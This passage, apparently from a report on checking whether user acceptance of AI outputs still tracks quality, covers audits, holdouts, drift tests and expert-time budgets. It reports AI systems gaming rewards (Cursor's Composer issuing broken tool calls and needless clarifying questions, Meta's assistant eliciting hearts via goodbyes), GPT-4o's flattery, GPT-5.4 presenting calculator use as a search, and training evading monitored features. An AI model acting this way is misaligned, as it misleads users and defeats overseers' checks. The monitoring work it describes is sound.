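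That share differs from the share of changes that developers later reverted. The company's total volume grew about 9% a month, roughly tripling in a little over a year. If developers reverted 5% of each month's changes two months later, reverts would make up only about 4.2% of the current month's changes, because the monthly total would have grown in the meantime. Growth can therefore hide a rise in failures. Grouping changes by the month they were merged would avoid this.

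He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week, developers whose change was AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than developers whose change was not. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which faulty code would not explain, so they were probably just busier. The data did not link fixes to particular lines of code, so this comparison couldn't show whether a fix repaired the earlier change.

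The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret them that way. They had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

Human review also declined over the same period. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes without AI, the figure was 46%.

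A low revert rate can mean that the code is good or that few people are looking at it. In the earlier formula, v may have fallen. If people notice half of the bad accepted answers in World A, the visible failure rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0%, ignoring events with other causes. If they notice only 15% in World B, it is 0.325 × 0.15 = 4.9%. The delayed outcome would then fail to show the decline, just as acceptance did. An operator should therefore track both how often people re-examine accepted work and how often they reverse it.

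### Accepted fixes that did not work

Some faults give nobody a reason to look again. If a change is supposed to make a program faster and does nothing, the program still works and no one complains. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied changes of this kind that AI coding agents had submitted to public projects. The owner of one project merged a 19-line change after four minutes. The change was supposed to store audio data for reuse but never stored it, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

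Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes. They measured the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes, and judged each change at the largest size. A change passed if it cut typical resource use by at least 5% and reached any specific figure the agent had claimed.

| Result | Merged changes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved the program, but by less than the agent claimed | 3 |
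| No significant gain | 6 |
| Made the program slower | 3 |

The tests that came with the changes would rarely have caught the failures. In 17 of the 28 cases where these tests could run on the old code, the old code passed them too, so passing did not show that the new code was better.

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs within its intended use. One faster search missed entries that a program had added in descending order. The project later fixed that error, so a delayed outcome did reveal it, but only after someone had used an input that triggered it.

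These figures are not a failure rate for AI-written code in general, because Qi and colleagues chose changes they could build and measure, which favoured small ones whose gains disappear easily. They also re-tested 23 rejected changes with a simpler method and reproduced the claimed improvement in six, which suggests that maintainers had turned down some useful work.

An operator could re-run a random sample of accepted changes in the same way, or have experts grade old outputs. Either check replaces the unknown v with a deliberate search, so the result no longer depends on who happened to notice a fault. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies review past work to see how effective oversight was, though they rate this as the most laborious of their oversight measures.

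### Harm that never reaches the operator

A voter who misses a registration deadline because of an assistant's wrong answer may never learn why, and has little reason to tell the operator. Someone who follows bad medical advice is more likely to go to a doctor than back to the assistant. Other harms fall on people who never used the assistant, such as the customers of a business that installed faulty code. The operator can ask a random sample of users a month later what happened, but people who don't know that an answer was wrong can't report it.

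Problems can also build up gradually, without any single event to detect. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared code before and after programmers adopted 8,985 suggestions from reviewers. Suggestions from AI agents were followed by larger increases in the code's size and complexity than suggestions from people. More complex code is not necessarily wrong, but it may slow down every later change, and counting reverts would not detect that slowdown.

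Outcomes may also arrive too late to protect the people who used a faulty version of a model. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so a fault that takes a month to surface may belong to a version the company replaced long ago. Finding the fault can still expose a weakness in the training method or provide new test items.

### Keeping some users on the old version

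Many things besides quality affect later outcomes. Users may leave because of a price rise, and support cases may increase during a holiday season. A randomised holdout separates these causes from the effect of a new version. The operator keeps a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version and compares their outcomes with everyone else's. A price rise affects both groups, so it doesn't explain a difference between them.

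Suppose the example assistant has 50,000 users and the operator withholds the new version from 5% of them, or 2,500. After 12 weeks, 10.0% of the holdout group and 11.5% of the other users have left. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2, so the new version probably drives some users away. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small size of the holdout group, so a larger one would narrow the margin.

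Comparing acceptance in the same two groups makes the test more informative. If the new version has higher acceptance but worse later outcomes, the operator has direct evidence of a surrogate paradox.

The operator has to assign versions by user, or by team if colleagues share code and answers. Otherwise the new version's faults can spread to people in the holdout. Members of a team also tend to stay or leave together, so 100 teams of 25 people provide less information than 2,500 separate users. If the operator releases several versions during the 12 weeks, the holdout measures their combined effect and can't show which one caused a decline.

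A holdout can compare versions only on outcomes that the operator can see. If both versions give the same wrong registration deadline, or if their users never report the harm, the two groups will look alike. People in the holdout also miss out on the improvement when the new version is better. If the new version fixes a dangerous fault, the operator should end the holdout and give them the fix.

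## Changes in the make-up of accepted outputs

Delayed outcomes can take weeks to arrive, but an operator can examine the outputs immediately. Without judging quality, software can measure their length, sort them by topic, and count how many contain hedging, a refusal, agreement with the user or a clarifying question.

### What a count can reveal

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chat assistant partly to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned users a version with or without this training. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% without the training, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often use a heart to close a conversation, so training on hearts rewarded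 goodbyes. A separate reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, scored this version 16% lower for helpfulness.

The rise in goodbyes was much easier to detect than the rise in hearts. Users attach a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so by the sample-size formula for audits, detecting a 28% rise takes about 230,000 replies from each version. Detecting the rise in "bye" takes about 620. Measuring reply length would not have helped, because it changed by only 2%. Han and colleagues had made sure the reward depended little on length, and the training mainly changed the tone.

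An operator can also compare accepted outputs with rejected ones. Suppose 10% of the example assistant's good answers and 40% of its bad ones contain a hedge, such as "I'm not certain". In World A, 13% of accepted answers and 28% of rejected ones contain a hedge, a gap of 15 points. Suppose the assistant then moves to World B and its bad answers sound more confident, so that only 25% of them contain a hedge. The gap between accepted and rejected answers falls to about 6 points, but the share of all answers with a hedge stays at 16%, so an operator who tracked only the overall share would miss the change.

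### How Cursor caught the clarifying questions

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Each cycle turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions before release. A cycle can take as little as five hours. In randomised comparisons, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, which suggested that the training helped. But the model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

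Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

Discarding those examples could also inflate the acceptance rate. Suppose users accept 90% of the results on 700 easy tasks and 30% on 300 hard ones, which is 72% overall. If broken calls remove half of the hard tasks from the data, the rate rises to 79%. The operator would need to count the discarded examples to see why.

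The other exploit was Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, which Cursor stopped by changing the reward. Monitoring caught it because each unnecessary question replaced an edit, so the editing rate fell as the exploit spread. Acceptance could have risen at the same time. Suppose an agent makes 900 edits in 1,000 requests, and users accept 95% of the 600 safe edits and 50% of the 300 risky ones. Overall acceptance is 80%. If questions replace 200 of the risky edits, acceptance rises to 89%, while the editing rate falls from 90% to 70%. About 60 requests from each version are enough to detect that fall.

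Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so the count did not show that the questions were harmful, and someone had to find out why Composer was asking more often. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended work) is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is plausible for faults users notice, but some users may see an unnecessary question as a sign of care.

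When releases are frequent, an operator should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor, because small changes can add up. A new version every five hours means about 34 a week. If the editing rate fell by half a percentage point with each version, detecting a single step would take about 58,000 requests per version, but detecting the week's total fall of 17 points would take only about 80 requests from each end of the week. Frequent releases also lead to more false alarms. Applying the three-standard-deviation rule to 20 independent counts for all 34 versions would produce nearly two a week.

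Counting specific failures can help when complaints are ambiguous. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that early reports of worse answers from Claude were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In 2026, a director at the chip company AMD searched Claude Code logs for failures such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar, these rose from none in early March to about 10 a day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints from that period to three product changes.

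### Two tests for changes nobody thought to count

An operator may not know which feature will change. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same source, without naming a feature in advance. One such test trains a classifier to tell last month's accepted outputs from this month's:

1. The operator draws 2,000 accepted outputs from each month and labels each one with its month.
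2. It trains a classifier on half of the outputs from each month.
3. The classifier guesses the month of the other 2,000 outputs. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time.
4. The operator checks whether the accuracy is too high to be chance. With 2,000 guesses, anything above about 51.8% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

If the classifier is right 56% of the time, the two months' outputs almost certainly differ. At a minimum, roughly 12% of this month's outputs (2 × 0.56 − 1) would have to change for the two mixes to match. The operator should first remove dates and references to current events, because these would let the classifier identify the month even if the assistant behaved as before.

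The second test uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two outputs are:

1. Software converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
2. The kernel scores every pair of outputs. A common choice gives 1 to identical outputs and close to 0 to very different ones.
3. The operator averages the scores for pairs within last month (A), pairs within this month (B) and pairs with one output from each month (C). The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is A + B − 2C.
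4. The operator shuffles the month labels many times and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the test is positive.

For example, suppose the kernel gives 1 when two outputs have the same format and 0 when they don't. Last month 20% of outputs were lists and the rest were prose. This month half are lists. Then A is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, B is 0.50 and C is 0.50, so the statistic is 0.18. If the share of lists had stayed at 20%, the statistic would be zero.

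The kernel determines which differences the test can find, so the format kernel, for example, would miss a change in tone. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which uses kernel tests to check which model a provider is serving, notes that a kernel that can detect any difference given enough samples may still miss differences in small ones. It recommends kernels that compare the text more directly, for example by counting the substitutions needed to make two outputs match.

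In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared both tests on images altered by adding noise, rotating them or removing some categories. They also tried the simpler approach of separately testing each output of a classifier already trained for the main task. For this they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last month's answers and 25% of this month's have fewer than 100 words, the gap for length is at least 15 percentage points.

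| Test | Shifts detected with 100 images | Shifts detected with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on an existing classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% |
| Kernel test, with its best image representation | 43% | 61% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% |

The separate tests did well even with a strict correction for running many at once. Under that correction, an operator checking 20 features would test each at the 0.25% level to keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The results come from small images and older models, so the ranking may differ for text.

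Simple tests are also more common in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and articles. Nineteen used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to monitor changes in input data, and one used the kernel statistic. Only one of the 136 monitored user engagement or business value, so the literature on monitoring contains little about acceptance.

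### What a positive result means

A positive test means that the outputs differ, which could be an improvement, a decline or neither. When Rabanser and colleagues tested the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found a clear difference. Many of the images that looked most unlike the training set were sixes with a slightly different slant. The difference did not harm the model's accuracy.

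Similar alarms occur in real systems. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022), every reported Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant, but none indicated a problem that mattered in practice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected a change in one live model where the decoded tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

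Large samples make harmless alarms more common. With 100,000 answers a week, a rise in hedging from 16% to 16.5% would usually be statistically significant, though few operators would care. The operator can instead set a minimum size for a change that matters, but a general-purpose minimum can be too high. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, describes a common industry rule that raises an alarm when the population stability index exceeds 0.2. This index adds up, over all categories,

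(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If 10% of good answers and 40% of bad answers still contain hedging, moving from World A to World B raises the share of all answers with hedging from 16% to 22%. The index is only about 0.02, even though the share of good answers has fallen by 20 percentage points.

An overall test, like an overall acceptance rate, can miss a large change in a small group. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that monitors for particular kinds of harmful content detected risks that an overall measure of changes in the text missed.

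After a positive test, someone has to find out what changed. The classifier can rank this month's outputs by how confidently it assigns them to this month. A person can then read the top-ranked outputs, and experts can grade them. Rabanser and colleagues found that such grading distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones and needed far fewer labels than the number of examples used in the test. But the grades cover only the most unusual outputs, so the operator still needs a random audit to estimate the overall error rate.

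A language model can help describe the difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a model about 20 pairs of responses and asks it to describe how the two sets differ. Another model then scores new responses by how well they fit the description, without knowing which set they came from. The description fails if the scores don't separate the two sets, which guards against plausible explanations that fit only the initial examples.

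### When quality falls but the counts stay the same

Let x stand for everything a monitor records about an output, including whether the user accepted it, and let y be whether the output is good. The joint distribution has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

A test that uses only x can detect only changes in P(x). If P(x) stays the same while the probability that an output is good falls from 0.80 to 0.60, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm just 5% of the time, even with millions of outputs.

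The example assistant can move from World A to World B without changing anything the monitor records. In World A, 10% of good answers and 40% of bad ones contain hedging, as before. In World B, 40% of bad answers still contain hedging, but no good answers do.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Accepted answers | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Accepted answers that hedge | 7,200 good + 3,200 bad = 10,400 | 0 good + 10,400 bad = 10,400 |
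| Rejected answers | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejected answers that hedge | 800 good + 4,800 bad = 5,600 | 0 good + 5,600 bad = 5,600 |

The acceptance rate, the share of hedged answers and the gap between accepted and rejected answers are identical. Another feature might reveal the change, but the argument applies to any set of features whose values stay the same.

Solozobov demonstrated this on records of 1.37 million loans by changing the recorded outcomes while leaving the borrowers' details unchanged. All four monitors showed exactly zero change in every period because none of them used the outcomes. Alarms based on disagreement between models can fail in the same way, but alarms based on expert labels can detect such a change because the labels record y.

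Even a monitor that has access to the true outcomes can miss a change if it tracks a summary of them that the change doesn't affect. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how surprising each new observation is under the forecaster's model. It detects most shifts in the average but misses those along one particular line, because they leave its measure of surprise unchanged.

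Training can produce changes that escape a monitor's summary without anyone intending it, although Rabanser and colleagues speculated that such changes would be very rare unless someone was trying to evade the monitor. At Meta, after Han and colleagues limited the reward for length, training raised the number of hearts through a more cheerful tone instead. If an operator penalises changes in every feature it monitors, training can still exploit unmonitored features, so it is safer to keep some of the monitored counts out of the reward.

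### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled outputs

When the features change, the operator may want to calculate how far quality has fallen. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this requires an assumption about what stayed the same. Without one, the same old labelled data and new unlabelled data are consistent with more than one accuracy on the new data.

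Suppose audits showed World A's hedging rates last month, and this month the share of answers that hedge has risen from 16% to 22%. The operator could make either of two assumptions:

- An answer with a given feature is as likely to be good as before. Last month, 50% of hedged answers and about 86% of the others were good, so q is now 0.22 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.857, or about 0.78.
- Good and bad answers each hedge as often as before. Then 0.10q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.22, so q is 0.60.

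The first assumption is called covariate shift and the second label shift. They give estimates that differ by 18 points on the same data, and more unlabelled answers would not show which is right. Garg and colleagues also showed that no single method can be correct in both situations.

They nevertheless developed a method that often works well. It uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of outputs below it equals the known error rate. If 10% of audited answers are bad, the operator sets the threshold so that 10% of all the audited answers fall below it. If 14% of next month's answers fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 14%. On a range of image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

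This estimate is reliable, however, only while the share of answers below the confidence threshold still matches the error rate. If training on acceptance makes a model more confident in its wrong answers, fewer answers will fall below the threshold, and the estimated error rate will drop as the true rate rises.

### When the users change

Acceptance can also change because different people are using the product. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,239 code suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers who had accepted more suggestions over the previous week were more likely to accept the next one. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no meaningful difference.

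Jiang and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion 97.3% of the time. Developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so predicting rejection every time would have been right about 90% of the time. Without any information about the developer's history, the model's accuracy fell to 90.3%. The version of the programming software also mattered, probably because it reflected which AI model the developer had.

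This study did not check whether the suggestions were correct. Some developers may accept more because they are less critical, and others because the model is better at their kind of work. Either way, a change in who uses the product can change acceptance even if the quality of the model's work for each person stays the same.

Suppose regular users accept 85% of the example assistant's answers and new users accept 60%, although both groups receive equally good answers. If regular users receive 80% of the answers, overall acceptance is 80%. If a marketing campaign brings in new users and the regular users' share falls to 60%, acceptance drops to 75% even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

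The mix of tasks can change quickly too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Success rates also varied with expertise. Firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, appeared in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users with intermediate or greater expertise. These figures are a model's estimates from the transcripts, but differences this large could easily hide a modest change in the product.

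### Comparing like with like

To separate a change in users from a change in their judgements, the operator can calculate acceptance for each group and combine the results using a fixed mix:

adjusted acceptance = Σ (group's share in the reference month × group's acceptance now)

The table shows a month in which fewer new users sign up and acceptance falls by four points in both groups.

| | Reference month | This month |
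|---|---|---|
| Regular users' share of answers | 80% | 96% |
| Regular users' acceptance | 85% | 81% |
| New users' acceptance | 60% | 56% |
| Overall acceptance | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance adjusted to the reference mix | 80% | 76% |

Overall acceptance stays at 80% because the change in users cancels the fall. The adjusted figure shows the fall, but not whether the answers got worse or the users got stricter.

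The same principle applies to two-sample tests. The operator can draw the same number of outputs from each combination of topic, language and type of user in both months, then compare the two samples. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a more general test, which detects only differences that a permitted change, such as a new mix of users, cannot explain.

The operator should define the groups by things the new version cannot affect, such as the user's language or their acceptance rate before the release. Grouping by features of the output can hide the problem. At Cursor, a comparison limited to requests that led to an edit would have left out every request where Composer asked an unnecessary question instead.

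The operator can also compare accepted outputs with all outputs. If the accepted ones have changed but the full set has not, the likely cause is a change in who is accepting or how they judge. If both have changed, either the model or the requests may be responsible. To separate those two, the operator can send the same prompts to the old and new versions. Han and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to predict how many hearts a new version would receive, and across ten versions the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results from live users. Fixed prompts become less representative of what people ask over time, so the operator should add recent ones while keeping the old set for comparison.

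## What to conclude when the checks conflict

In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that the new version generally did well on tests with fixed prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some expert testers who had talked to the model felt it was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and completed the release on 25 April.

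The new model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

### What each result could have shown

The fixed-prompt tests covered skills such as maths and coding, so they could have detected a loss of those skills. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so good scores could not rule it out.

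The A/B test measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to maximize. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Both results could mean that the model was more useful or more flattering. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study of 2,405 people in which participants preferred sycophantic models, although a single exchange with one made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict.

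Only the testers could notice the problem, although OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the A/B results over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers presumably also dislike some updates that turn out well.

Made-up figures show how an operator could weigh the two results. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates are badly sycophantic. Testers object to 60% of these and 10% of the others, while A/B tests favour 80% of the sycophantic updates and 50% of the others. If the two results are independent within each group, 48 sycophantic updates and 45 others will draw an objection and win the A/B test. An update with both results therefore has a 52% chance of being sycophantic. If the operator knew only about the objection, the chance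 would be 40%, so the favourable A/B result should make them more worried.

An audit of the A/B conversations could have settled the question. If the share of flattering replies had doubled from 10% to 20%, grading about 200 random replies from each version would probably have revealed the increase.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

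OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. However, return visits would not have revealed the sycophancy, because the sycophantic version had done better on that measure too.

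A better remedy came with the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o did not fully solve the problem, because that version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Comparing a new version with the previous one can reveal only what changed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and some protested that the newer model was cold, Fortune (2026) reports. Other evidence came much later. By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, though a lawsuit does not establish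 that the model caused the harm.

### The two worlds under all five checks

Suppose the example assistant moves from World A to World B, so that acceptance stays at 80% while the share of bad answers doubles. An operator running all five kinds of check would get very different results from each.

With 400 random audits in each period, the bad share rises from 20% to 40%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8/400 + 0.4 × 0.6/400), or 3.2 percentage points. The rise is more than six standard errors, far too large to be chance. With 100 planted faults in each period, f rises from 0.40 to 0.65, which is 3.7 standard errors.

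Comparing independent measures doesn't always help. If an LLM judge approves the same bad answers as users do, its approval rate and its agreement with users can stay flat even as quality falls. By contrast, a database check that catches half of all bad answers, whether or not users accept them, would fail 4,000 accepted answers a week in World A and 13,000 in World B.

Visible failures would rise later, or stay almost flat if people also became less likely to notice them. Surface features such as hedging might not change.

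These results are compatible, because the acceptance formula allows acceptance to hold steady when quality falls and users miss more of the errors.

The formula can also reveal a faulty check. Suppose the audits estimate q at 0.60, but users still accept only 40% of planted faults and 90% of known-good outputs. The formula predicts 70% acceptance. If observed acceptance is 80%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, at least one measurement is wrong. The planted faults may be easier to spot than the model's own, or the experts may have become stricter.

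### Which checks find which failures

| Failure | Random expert audits | Known-answer items | Independent measures | Delayed outcomes | Make-up of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | Yes, if the sample is large enough | Prompts reveal it on the topics they cover | Yes, if one measure catches errors that users miss | Yes, after a lag, if people notice the failures | Only if bad outputs look different from good ones |
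| Rare, severe fault | Usually not, because a small sample may contain no cases | Yes, if someone writes prompts that provoke it | A judge can scan every output, if it recognises the fault | One report may be enough, but the harm has already happened | Only if the fault has a distinctive word or format |
| Harm to a small group | Only if the operator oversamples the group | Only if the prompts resemble the group's requests | Only if the operator separates results by group | Yes, if the people affected report it | Only if the operator separates counts by group |
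| Users become laxer | Yes, if the operator looks up acceptance for the audited outputs | Yes, because planted faults measure f | More accepted outputs fail another measure, though a worse model has the same effect | More accepted outputs fail later, though a worse model has the same effect | Accepted outputs may change while the full set does not |
| Unforeseen fault | Yes, if it is common and experts can recognise it | No, because nobody has written an item for it | Only if the measures disagree about it | Yes, if it has visible consequences | A two-sample test may reveal a change but not whether it is harmful |

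An operator may not know which small group to look at. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those users also sent 0.07% of messages, about three in four random samples of 400 messages would include none of theirs. OpenAI instead worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

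People often discover unforeseen faults because someone finds an output odd. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins and gremlins, a habit that no evaluation had flagged. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues investigating its verbal habits to count "goblin" and "gremlin" too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch.

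Counting the words helped only after someone thought to do it, and the cause became clearer when OpenAI broke the counts down by personality. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured such words, and the habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

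### When a silent check is evidence

A check that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it would probably have raised one had the fault been there. The odds of a fault after a silent check are

odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a check has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds that acceptance has stopped tracking quality by 0.20/0.95, cutting them to about a fifth. With 10% power, it multiplies them by 0.95, which tells the operator almost nothing. OpenAI's test set had no power to detect flattery because it didn't test for sycophancy.

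Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Users complained, but the company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that grades only the final answer will rarely detect errors that the model usually corrects along the way, even if they annoy users.

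Pooling can also leave a check with too little statistical power to detect a problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three product changes caused the complaints, and that each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Suppose a change affects 10% of traffic and raises the bad share there from 20% to 40%. The overall bad share rises by only 2 points. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 6,500 random audits per period, compared with about 80 within the affected slice.

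OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, the share of replies that broke its safety policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments with real users showed no such increase. OpenAI decided to release the model, continue monitoring and investigate the discrepancy (*GPT-5.6*, 2026).

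Both results could be correct, because real users seldom behave like the simulated ones. But the online result is reassuring only if the sample was large. If 1 in 10,000 replies to real users normally breaks the self-harm policy, detecting a threefold increase with 80% power requires about 78,000 replies from each version. OpenAI did not report a sample size with the result.

### Which result should prevail

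When a random sample and a set of difficult cases give different estimates of how often a model fails, the random sample should prevail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations with an existing model, had the candidate model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those seen after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in only 7.

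Random samples can still mislead if the test differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The prediction was too low mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

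A confirmed case of a rare but severe fault should outweigh a good average. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests that deliberately provoke such failures. *AgentX* (2026) describes a comparable rule in a system that automatically revises product recommendation software. A/B results are the authoritative measure of success, but guardrail metrics can veto a change. Each guardrail tracks a particular kind of damage, so the veto does not protect against damage that none of them measures.

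An alarm should prompt an investigation before it overrides anything, because the test may be at fault. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on a test for hateful content, and OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

A bad delayed outcome should count for more than a good one. If experts approved an answer that later caused a failure, they probably lacked some information. If they found a fault but nobody has complained, the user may not have noticed it.

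The operator can often act before knowing which result is right. Suppose releasing a bad version does ten times as much harm as delaying a good one for a week. If p is the chance that the version is bad, delay is better whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%. In the earlier example, the chance was 52% after the testers objected, so the operator should have delayed the release and graded a sample.

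### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the example assistant's operator has 200 hours of expert time per period. Using all of it on 400 random 30-minute audits would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 20% to about 28%. The table shows another way to use the time.

| Use of expert time | Hours | Change it can detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 240 random audits | 120 | Bad answers overall rise from 20% to 31% |
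| 80 audits of one high-risk group | 40 | Bad answers in that group rise from 20% to 40% |
| 60 planted faults, at 20 minutes each | 20 | f rises from 40% to 65% |
| Reserve for investigating alarms | 20 | Depends on the alarm |

This plan gives up about 3 points of sensitivity to a general decline. In return, the operator can monitor a risky group, measure whether users are becoming laxer and look into surprises. The move from World A to World B would still show up in the 240 random audits as a rise of nearly five standard errors.

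Spreading the budget across more checks could leave all of them too weak. With 15 planted faults instead of 60, the chance of detecting the same rise in f would be only about 30%. If the operator cannot include enough items to give a check reasonable power, it is usually better to drop that check and spend the time on random audits.

LLM judges, event logs and word counts use little expert time, so the operator can run them continuously and use the results to decide where to use the reserved expert hours. Twenty hours is enough for 40 audits of a suspicious slice. If half the answers there are bad, the margin of error is about ±15 points, which is precise enough to decide whether a larger audit is worthwhile.

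### When a check becomes a target

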